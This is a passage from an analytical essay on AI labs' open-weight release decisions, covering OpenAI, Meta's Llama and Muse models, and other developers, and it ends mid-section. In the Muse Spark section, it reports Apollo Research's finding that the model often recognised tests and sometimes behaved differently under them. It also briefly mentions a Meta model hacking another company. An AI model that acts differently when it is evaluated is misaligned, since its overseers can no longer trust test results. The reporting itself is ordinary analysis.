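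OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell them, but OpenAI kept the training data and the full training method private. It had postponed the release for more safety tests, in which its own researchers tried to make the larger model dangerous by training it further on biology and hacking. They concluded that even with this training, the model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

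In October 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models adapted from gpt-oss that check text against a safety policy the user writes.

Altman's principles of April 2026 promise wide access to AI but not open weights. He wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and describes doing so through easy-to-use systems and cheaper computing. This matches the meaning Sutskever gave to "Open" in 2016 but differs from what Altman himself had told Levy.

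### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, and later added Microsoft. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by building a business with the $38 million he had donated. Openness was a side issue in the case. According to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, his lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI had already kept GPT-3 closed for more than two years by the time of that deal.

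The most revealing document in the three-week trial was Brockman's journal. Musk's lawyers quoted a note from November 2017 that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the non-profit into a company without Musk. They also quoted a passage about what to tell him, in which Brockman wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a business with a stated social purpose.

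OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts, which show that Musk himself had talked in September 2017 about moving from a non-profit to some kind of company. OpenAI says, and the extracts support, that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit on his terms, and that they refused because they might not be able to keep such a promise. The extracts also include Brockman's fear that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit, "just without him".

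On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the charitable trust claim had a three-year limit. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until the Microsoft deal of 2023. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019. The jurors took less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

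The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports the company's position that it never promised to remain a non-profit forever. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that its lawyers also argued that Musk's donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The company's own argument about competition is close to the capital explanation.

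Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that he may struggle, because when the time limit for suing began is a question of fact and the judge found substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

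If the verdict stands, a pledge that a lab drops gradually will be hard for anyone to enforce. A donor who sues at the first small step has little harm to show, but by the time the change is obvious, the deadline to sue may have passed.

### Which explanation fits

The table compares OpenAI's main decisions with the four explanations.

| Decision | Position | Principle | Danger | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
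| Charter predicts less publishing (2018) | Poor fit, since OpenAI trailed | Poor fit | Good fit | Possible, since it sought investors |
| GPT-2 held back, then released (2019) | Fits the delay but not the release | Fits the release | Good fit | Poor fit, since it sold no access |
| GPT-3 sold through an API (2020) | Good fit | Poor fit | Partial fit | Good fit |
| GPT-4's methods withheld (2023) | Good fit | Poor fit | Partial fit | Good fit |
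| gpt-oss released (2025) | Good fit, since free rivals were close | Partial fit | Good fit, since it added little risk | Good fit, since GPT-5 stayed closed |

The timing fits poorly with the explanation that OpenAI became less open because its competitive position changed. Sutskever expected in 2016 that it would share less, Brockman had stopped encouraging papers by January 2018, and OpenAI announced the change in its Charter that April. OpenAI trailed Google throughout this period. Google released the weights of its language model BERT in late 2018, so the richer company was the more open one on that occasion.

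The emails document OpenAI's ambition to lead but do not connect it to the plan to share less. The founders said in 2015 that they wanted a leading institution, and Sutskever's plan of July 2017 called for "an overwhelming hardware advantage", so a defender of the position explanation could argue that OpenAI planned to share less because it hoped to lead. However, Sutskever justified being less open by the approach of powerful AI, which would have applied to a trailing lab too.

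The position and capital explanations both fit the record much better from GPT-3 onwards. They are hard to separate, because OpenAI got its first valuable product and its first clear lead at about the same time. The emails support capital as the cause of the move to a for-profit, since the founders began planning it in 2017, when they thought they were losing. The GPT-4 report supports position, because a company can sell access to a model without hiding how it trained it. OpenAI withheld those details to slow its rivals down, and more or less admits this in the report by referring to the competitive landscape.

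Danger is the best explanation for OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model, and it may explain part of the secrecy around GPT-4. Ordinary criminals could not have done much with details of GPT-4's size or training method, because they could not afford to train a copy. A rival lab could, and Bostrom's argument gives even a safety-minded lab a reason not to help others catch up. Danger does not explain why OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private after similar models became freely available.

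In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, a firm decides whether to release its model openly by whether its lead over the best free model passes a threshold. OpenAI's return to open weights in 2025 fits this account better than one based on its rank among labs. OpenAI had not fallen behind its closed rivals by any clear measure, but DeepSeek had released a capable model for free, and a model of similar ability was no longer worth much as a paid product.

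Principle is the least supported explanation for how OpenAI acted as a company, because OpenAI never openly released a language model that it could have sold for much. GPT-2 and Whisper are slight evidence for this explanation. Individuals may still have held stable views. Sutskever, for example, expected in 2016 that openness would have to end, and he defended its end in 2023.

### A reversal planned in private

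Sutskever planned to share at first and stop as AI came closer, and OpenAI roughly did so. His plan was therefore not time-inconsistent in Kydland and Prescott's sense. The move to a for-profit was not time-inconsistent either, because the founders had learned something new about costs.

The remark about recruitment comes closer to time inconsistency. A promise of openness helps a lab attract researchers but is less useful once they have joined, and time inconsistency usually arises from this kind of change. But Sutskever foresaw the change and approved of it, so the plan was consistent for him. It would still have looked just like a broken promise to a recruit who took Altman's interview at face value.

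There is a good case that the plan was prudent. The founders had read a serious argument that openness could become dangerous, and binding themselves to publish whatever they built would have been reckless. The original announcement included the word "safely", and Brockman was willing to tell *Wired* about the exception within three months. OpenAI stated in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less.

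But they could prudently have corrected Altman's statement in January 2016 by announcing that they would share their work until it became dangerous. Alexander had ended his essay hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding what not to share too quickly, so its critics would have welcomed the news, though some recruits might have been less keen. In 2017 Brockman worried that it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit when they might soon change course. By that standard, it was misleading to let the public believe for even a few months that everything would be available to everyone, though the early hints in the press make it a fairly mild case.

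OpenAI says it never made the promise. In a March 2024 post, it argued that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and that Musk understood this. It quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" as proof, but the body of the post cuts off the email just before the words about recruitment. OpenAI added that it serves its mission by making useful tools widely available, including a free version of ChatGPT.

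This is a strong reply to Musk, who had agreed in writing, but a weaker one to everyone else, who could not read the email and had heard Altman say that OpenAI's work would be open source. It also covers only part of what happened later, because the exception the founders discussed in 2016 was for dangerous technology. None of them suggested then that OpenAI might withhold its methods because other companies wanted to build the same thing, the reason Sutskever put first in 2023.

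Altman has since promised that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The same statement omits the assist clause without explanation.

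## Meta's record on open weights, 2023 to 2026

Meta released the weights of its main language models from 2023, but withheld those of its newest model in April 2026, when three rivals' models were still ahead. Four months later it returned to open releases, although it had not fallen further behind. A tendency for labs to open up when they trail and close when they lead would not explain either change.

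Meta is a good case for studying the effect of competitive position because much else about the company stayed the same. Mark Zuckerberg ran it throughout, and advertising paid for its research whether or not its models earned anything. But Meta went from fairly close to the frontier in 2024 to well behind in 2025, and was close again in late 2026. The table lists its main language models, first the Llama family and then the Muse family.

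| Date | Model | Release | Licence | Distance from the frontier | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers | Research only | Well behind GPT-4, announced in March | Helping researchers who lack computing power |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open weights | Free for all but the largest companies | Behind GPT-4 | Outside innovation and scrutiny |
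| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights | Similar, but users may train other models on its output | Close | Wide access, and becoming the industry standard |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights | Similar | Well behind | Openness speeds up innovation |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | None for the weights | Behind three rivals' models | Safety and the risk of helping rivals, both raised in 2025 |
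| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights | Apache 2.0, with few restrictions | Far behind, as a small model | Wide access and American leadership |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Paid access | Close to the best | Specialised models for everyone to follow |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights | Meta's own, with commercial limits | Behind the best Chinese open models | Freedom to run advanced models anywhere |

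### Llama and the conditions for openness

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week someone had put them online for anyone to download. Meta released Llama 2 to the public that July. Its licence let most businesses use the model for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's biggest competitors, needed Meta's permission. The licence also barred everyone from using the model's output to improve other language models.

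In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, as Meta launched Llama 3, Zuckerberg explained when the company might stop releasing its model weights openly. He said he was very much in favour of open source, but "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". Meta would not release a model if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg said he thought the decision depended less on a model's behaviour than on whether Meta could mitigate it.

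Zuckerberg also had a commercial condition. Patel asked whether Meta would give away a completely safe model that had cost $10 billion. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. He pointed out that Meta doesn't give away the code for Instagram, but does give away infrastructure. When it published the designs of its servers and data centres, suppliers standardised on them, prices fell, and Meta saved billions. He hoped that outsiders would likewise find cheaper ways to run its models. If Meta spent $100 billion on AI over the years, a 10% saving would cover the $10 billion cost of the model Patel described.

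He said the calculation would be "trickier" if the model became "more of the product itself", because Meta would then be giving away what it sold. He didn't think Meta was in that situation yet.

Some investors already suspected that Meta's openness was temporary. Zuckerberg compared them to Romans before the emperor Augustus, who could understand peace only as a pause before the next war. He said people likewise assumed that open source was only a stage before a company made its technology proprietary. The investors proved partly right within two years, though the conditions Zuckerberg had already given Patel allowed for this.

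In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued partly from principle, saying that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread AI's benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also thought it was safer, because if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold bad actors in check.

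The rest of Zuckerberg's argument was about business. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue. He also wrote that AI was so competitive that releasing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* later quoted this passage.

The arguments about power and safety apply to any lab, and most of all to a leader. The business arguments hold only while Meta earns nothing from selling models and a small lead is worth little. If either condition changed, a company that cared only about the business case would stop releasing its weights, while one that cared enough about power and safety would keep releasing them and accept the loss.

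In the same essay, Zuckerberg predicted that from 2025 Llama models would become "the most advanced in the industry", according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. He made his strongest case for openness while publicly predicting that Meta would soon take the lead. This counts against the version of the position explanation in which labs act on the rank they expect to have. Perhaps he didn't believe the forecast, or hadn't thought about what he would do if it came true. But there is no sign in 2024 that expecting to lead made him want to close Meta's models.

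### Llama 4 and the letter of July 2025

The forecast failed. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics widely panned it as a dud, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta also admitted using special unreleased versions of the model to get better benchmark scores than the public version could. Zuckerberg later conceded in an interview that Llama 4 was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on" (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*).

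In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered some researchers pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) describes Wang as Mark Zuckerberg's plan to rescue Meta when he sensed it was fading.

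On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He wrote that he wanted its benefits shared as widely as possible, but that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

On Meta's earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg gave investors a further reason. He said some models were becoming so big that few other people could run them, so he wondered whether sharing them was useful "or if that's really just primarily helping competitors". He denied that his thinking had particularly changed, since Meta had always released some models and kept others. This was partly true, as Meta had withheld a speech-generation model called Voicebox in 2023 because people might misuse it. But he was now worried that openness gave away an advantage, an idea he had dismissed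 a year before the call.

Meta had little to protect in July 2025 because its best model was a disappointment, so Zuckerberg must have been thinking of models Meta had yet to build. This is the best documentary evidence that Meta's expected position influenced the company. The evidence is weaker because in 2024 he had also expected Meta to lead, but drew the opposite conclusion.

The point about size also fits badly with what Meta did next. Kahn quotes Meta's description of Muse Spark, the first model in the new family, as "small and fast by design", yet Meta kept that model closed. The open version Meta released later has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, though it uses only 42 billion at a time. Running it at home takes two top-of-the-range Apple desktop computers.

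### Muse Spark and its risk reports

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model scored 52 on a widely used index of general ability, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The differences on individual tests were often small. Kahn reports that it got 89.5% of a set of PhD-level science questions right, while the three rivals got between 92.7% and 94.3%. Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at programming and at long, unsupervised tasks.

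People could use Muse Spark in Meta's own app and website, and Meta offered selected partners a private preview of paid access. Kahn points out that this made it more closed than the leaders' models, which any developer could pay to use. But Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang* relays a report that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself.

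Meta's test results offer some support for a safety motive. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes elevated risks before Meta added safeguards, mainly from chemical and biological weapons. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version of the model that reasons for longer, says testers could not rule out "high risk" from these weapons for either version without safeguards.

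This matters more for a model people can download than for one Meta runs. Some of a hosted model's safeguards are separate systems that check requests and answers, and these aren't included when someone downloads the weights. Safety training is part of the weights, but Zuckerberg had agreed in a 2024 interview with Patel that users can undo it. Under the condition he set in that interview, a risk that Meta could control in its own app but not in a downloaded model was a good reason to keep Muse Spark closed.

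However, the reports can't show that these findings drove the decision. About eight months earlier, when work on the model had barely begun, Zuckerberg had warned that Meta might release less, and one of his reasons was commercial.

Later tests make it harder to argue that Meta kept Muse Spark closed because of the danger it posed. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, found that without safeguards version 1.1 might pose a high risk in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. One month later, Meta promised to release the weights of the version after 1.1. If total danger had been the reason for closing Muse Spark, Meta had even more reason to keep its successors closed.

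Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make up for the missing safeguards, and recommended that anyone using it add their own. It described the results as strong across the risks it measured. But tests of behaviour may be less reassuring for this family of models than for others. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta found early evidence that this affected the model's behaviour in a few tests, but decided this was no reason to delay the launch.

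### The return in August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model in 16 months. Meta trained the 30-billion-parameter model by distillation from its larger Muse models (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). It was Meta's first language model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

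Glimmer, which Meta released with open weights, was much weaker than Muse Spark 1.2, the company's closed flagship at the time. Glimmer scored 35 on the general index, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2 and 14 for Llama 4 Maverick (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Glimmer*, 2026). A week later, the Chinese company Alibaba had a slightly smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, that scored 52 (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026).

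Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks".

The same day, Meta published Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that the greatest danger is a few companies, governments or AI systems ending up with far more power than everyone else. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He made the same argument about hacking, saying that widely available AI would also help people find and repair flaws in their own systems.

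The analogy is weaker for biological weapons, because a stronger defence may take years to build and a single attack could be enough. Zuckerberg accepted that the risk was real but noted that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely done so. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve new cures faster. He would change course if harmful cases began to appear, but the weights would already be public by then.

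Zuckerberg's belief about concentrated power seems stable. In the 2024 interview he said he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than anyone else, and he told Axios much the same in 2026. But Meta's release policy changed twice while he held this belief, so it alone can't explain the policy.

Zuckerberg's principle of wide distribution can survive Meta's changes because he now ties it mainly to access. He promised free or affordable AI for billions of people, with open models as one part of the plan. As The Next Web put it, the distribution he champions comes through a Meta product, not downloadable weights. OpenAI had similarly said that "Open" meant sharing the benefits of AI. Both companies can honour the principle while selling their best models.

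Zuckerberg also changed his mind about the value of a lead. In 2024 he thought competitors copied each other so fast that a lead was hardly worth protecting, which was a reason to give models away. In the new essay he still wrote that rivals copy innovations within months, but he now saw this as a reason to hurry, because people always want the most advanced model and so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable".

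Meta released the open version of Muse Spark 66 days after promising it. It kept the weights to itself for about as long as the lead that Zuckerberg had called valuable. That may be a coincidence, since the extra safety training took time.

According to the essay, Meta would resume releasing some open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". If that is the reason, the closure was partly a pause while a new team was getting established, and had little to do with danger or strategy. This fits the plans for open models that Meta mentioned in April. It doesn't explain why Meta couldn't have published the weights of a finished model at the time, since publishing weights takes little work compared with training a model.

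### One model to sell and one to give away

Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 as a closed model. Developers could pay for access through an API or use it in Meta's programming tool, and only the tool's subscribers could use the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta calls the two models its most capable. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged that on standard benchmarks they were behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and similar to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

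Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks it is almost certainly Muse Spark 1.2 with the extra safety training, which would have lowered its score on the general index by only about one point. Meta had already replaced version 1.2 with Muse Spark 1.3, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed on 2 September. OpenAI had used similar timing with gpt-oss and GPT-5 the year before.

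Muse Spark Open was easily the best American open-weight model when it came out, but it still trailed two Chinese models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lambert estimated that it and another new American model roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. Without them, he wrote, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta soon lost the American lead to Amazon, whose Ergo was the top American open-weight model in Raschka's ranking by 3 December.

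The licence allows research and internal use, and many developers can build products with the model for free. Lambert lists four restrictions:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can deploy the model.
- Users have to accept a policy on what they may do with it, which is enough to disqualify the licence as open source in the strict sense.
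- These conditions also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it.

The revenue limit of $20 million a month is much tighter than the Llama 2 licence's limit of 700 million monthly users, which only a handful of companies had reached. A medium-sized business can reach the revenue limit. Other makers of open models have set similar limits so they can claim a share when hosting companies sell access to their models.

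The condition on outputs is hard to reconcile with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg defended the right to learn from anything you can observe. Lambert thinks the condition leaves developers unsure whether they can legally train other models on Muse Spark Open's outputs. Meta had allowed such training for Llama 3.1, with conditions. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

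### Rank, free rivals and sales

Meta's rank among all labs explains little of this. The index has changed over time, so scores from different months are not directly comparable, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives scores for older and newer models on one scale. On that scale the original Muse Spark scores 43, 8 points below GPT-5.4, one of the three models ahead of it in April. Muse Spark 1.1 was 9 points behind the leader in July, and Muse Spark 1.2 was 7 points behind in August, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. So Meta closed its best model when it was at least 8 points behind and promised open weights when it was 7 points behind.

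Meta did lose its lead over open-weight models. In April, only three models beat Muse Spark, all closed, so it was ahead of every model people could download. In July, its successor was tied at 51 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. By the time Meta released Muse Spark Open, other open-weight models had overtaken it. Meta opened its model only after losing its lead, as *Open Sourcing GPTs* predicts for a firm that can sell access.

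Meta's Llama releases fit this rule only if its last condition is applied. Mark Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that nothing else in open source compared with the largest Llama 3 models, but Meta could still give them away because it had no sales to lose.

The rule also can't fully explain Meta's return to open weights, since Meta was already talking about open versions of Muse in April, before the free models caught up. Meta may have intended all along to sell each generation and give away the previous one. A cautious lab that judged its models by marginal risk would have behaved in much the same way.

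Paid products help explain why Meta kept Muse Spark's weights closed. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the Meta Model API, which opened in July 2026, as the company's first paid access to its models. The API opened three months after Meta closed Muse Spark, but Meta was previewing it to partners on the day it launched the model, which suggests that it already planned to sell access. Zuckerberg had said that the model might become more of the product, and it did. By September Meta was also selling subscriptions to Muse, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its users, and Zuckerberg hoped eventually to take a small cut of the transactions it arranged.

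The licences are the best evidence of a commercial motive. Glimmer, which was worth little as a paid product, came with almost no conditions. Muse Spark Open was worth more, and its licence protects Meta from large companies that would profit from the model. Meta sold access to Muse Wonder, its most valuable model, and kept the weights. A safety policy might also be stricter with more capable models, but a rule based on a company's revenue does nothing for safety, because a small group planning an attack would be well under the limit.

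The capital explanation, by contrast, fits Meta only loosely. PPC Land puts its advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in one quarter, or about $237 billion a year at that rate, and notes that the August essay never mentions advertising. Few companies could better afford to keep giving models away. However, Meta had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, and investors would want a return. Meta could still have stayed open, but doing so had become more expensive than in 2023.

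Chinese competition explains Meta's return to open weights better than it explains the earlier decision to close Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg presented Meta's open models as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had come close to the American frontier. Free Chinese models reduced what Meta could charge for an older model and gave it a patriotic reason to release one. Customers also wanted open models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* argues that the cost of running AI had surged and that businesses wanted more control over the models they used. None of this had stopped Meta from closing Muse Spark in April, though Chinese open models were already strong.

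Politics may account for some of the timing. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes the advertising campaign Meta began in July about its optimistic view of AI. Zuckerberg also wrote a newspaper article on the same themes. In an August essay, he asked the government not to delay the release of American models or restrict distillation. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that use distillation to copy American models. An American company can make these requests more persuasively if it gives something away than if it only sells.

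Meta also had a reason to want good publicity. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company. The hack can't have prompted the campaign, which had begun in July. But Meta went ahead after the hack, when a lab that closed its models mainly out of fear might have waited a little.

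### A strategy or a pledge?

It is hard to find a promise by Meta to stay open, though Meta is often listed with OpenAI as a lab that broke one. In April 2024 Zuckerberg said he hadn't committed to releasing everything. In his essay that July he wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI, but he didn't specify which models it would release or for how long. That commitment is vague enough that Meta could meet it by releasing Glimmer and withholding every better model. The rest of the essay described a strategy, explaining why openness was good for Meta and the world.

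Mark Zuckerberg came closer to a promise in July 2025, when he told investors he expected Meta to "continue to produce and share leading open source models". Meta then released no open language model for a year. Zuckerberg had not committed to releasing one, but the decision was his, so listeners had reason to treat his statement as more than a forecast. Developers who had built their tools around Llama had the best grounds for complaint, because Meta had wanted their help in making Llama an industry standard.

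Zuckerberg was more candid about his reservations than OpenAI's founders. He said on a popular podcast that he might stop releasing model weights if the models became too dangerous, and that giving them away would be harder to justify if they became the product. Ilya Sutskever put his doubts about openness in a private email. Both of Zuckerberg's conditions were arguably met by 2026, so Meta's change of policy looks more like a plan with exceptions that most people had not noticed than an example of time inconsistency.

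Meta made clearer pledges in August 2026, including one on restraint. Zuckerberg promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release met them. He acknowledged that he controls Meta as its founder, so the directors' independence has limits, but his pledge gave outsiders something specific to check.

Meta also promised to release an open-weights version of Muse Spark 1.2 and gave a rough date. Keeping the promise meant giving away something Meta had recently been selling. Meta kept it about nine weeks later, under a restrictive licence, three days after putting a better model on sale.

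## Openness compared across AI developers

According to Mozilla, the top four models on one leading index were closed on 1 September 2026 and the next four were open. Several developers opened their models after falling behind, but hardly any waited until they led before closing them. The companies' histories therefore only partly support the idea that labs open their models when they trail and close them when they lead.

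### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it calculated the time since the best model of any kind was no better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, up from three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times with randomly resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. This threshold favors open models. If the open model's main score had to be higher, the gap would be six months.

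Raschka instead measures the lag of particular releases. When their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, but its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026. Epoch AI's average is longer than most of Raschka's figures partly because it includes the weeks when open developers release nothing new.

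The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Open developers may tune their models more aggressively to the public tests.

All these methods put the best open models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Part of this gap comes from release policy. If a lab sells each model for a while before giving it away, as OpenAI and Meta have roughly done, its open models are already old when they are released, however high the lab ranks.

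### Eight developers

The table leaves out OpenAI and Meta. A flagship is a developer's most capable model.

| Developer | Competitive position | Flagship | Changes of policy | Main source of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Overtaken in public by ChatGPT in late 2022, at the frontier by 2025 | Closed | Published less from 2023, released open Gemma models from 2024 | Advertising and cloud computing |
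| xAI | Behind in early 2024, at the frontier in July 2025 | Closed | Opened Grok-1, then only an older model | Subscriptions, paid access and advertising on X |
| Mistral | Fairly near the front in early 2024, well behind later | Open (Large 3, 2025) | Open at first, closed its flagship in 2024, opened a later one | Contracts with businesses and paid access |
| DeepSeek | Close in January 2025, further behind later | Open | Loosened its licences | Paid access, with backing from a hedge fund |
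| Alibaba | Behind | Closed | Opened its flagship in August 2026, closed the next in November | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Moonshot | Best open-weight model in December 2026 | Open | Kept its main models closed until July 2025 | Subscriptions and paid access |
| Baidu | Early start in China, then overtaken | Closed (Ernie 5.0, 2025) | Opened Ernie 4.5, then closed Ernie 5.0 | Advertising and cloud computing |
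| Anthropic | Behind in 2022, best public model in December 2026 | Closed | None | Paid access and subscriptions |

### Opening after falling behind

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, launched a rival to ChatGPT in March 2023 and kept its Ernie models closed. In April 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that open models would fall further and further behind. Ten months later, just after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, Baidu announced that it would open its next generation of models. Li told investors that DeepSeek had taught Baidu that opening its best models could greatly help adoption. Baidu released the Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025 under a permissive licence.

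The position explanation predicts this sequence, and Li's reason was openly commercial. But that November, Baidu sold its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, as a closed model, although it still had not taken the lead.

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, had one of China's most popular chatbots in 2024. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the chatbot had dropped from third to seventh in monthly users within a year, and described Moonshot's open release of its Kimi K2 model that month as an attempt to regain its position. Amazon is a possible American example of a developer turning to open release after falling behind. It offered its Nova models only through paid access, then in December 2026 released the weights of Ergo, a model about six months behind the frontier.

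After DeepSeek gave away a very good model, any closed model that was no better became hard to sell, whatever its developer's rank. That problem may have mattered more to Baidu and Moonshot than losing rank. The two companies may also have learned from DeepSeek how much attention an open release could attract, in which case their beliefs changed as well as their position.

### Closing on the way up

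Elon Musk sued OpenAI in a California court at the end of February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, which included openness. Within three weeks, his own AI company, xAI, released the weights of its model Grok-1 under a permissive licence. Grok-1 was well behind GPT-4, so xAI gave up few sales by releasing it.

xAI became much less open as it improved. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o3 and ahead of anything people could download. xAI sold access to it and kept the weights. The following month xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, a model from the previous year, under a licence that barred people from using it to train other large models. Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months.

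Musk said xAI would open each model generation once its successor was mature. This policy is more open than Anthropic's, but a company that wanted to give away only what it could no longer sell would do the same. Of the eight developers, xAI fits the position explanation best, but it fits the capital explanation about equally well because it was spending enormous sums on data centres at the same time.

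Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, gave away its first models with almost no conditions. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, which was available only through paid access. Mistral described it as second only to GPT-4 among models that developers could use this way. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *Le Monde* that sales would pay for expensive research and that Mistral would keep offering both open and commercial models.

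Mistral later fell well behind, and in December 2025 it released its new flagship, Mistral Large 3, as an open model. It seems to have closed models when it was near the top and opened them again after falling behind, but it also kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, when it was already far from the frontier. Mensch's explanation accounts for that decision better than Mistral's rank does, because a start-up with no other business has to sell something.

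### Closing while behind

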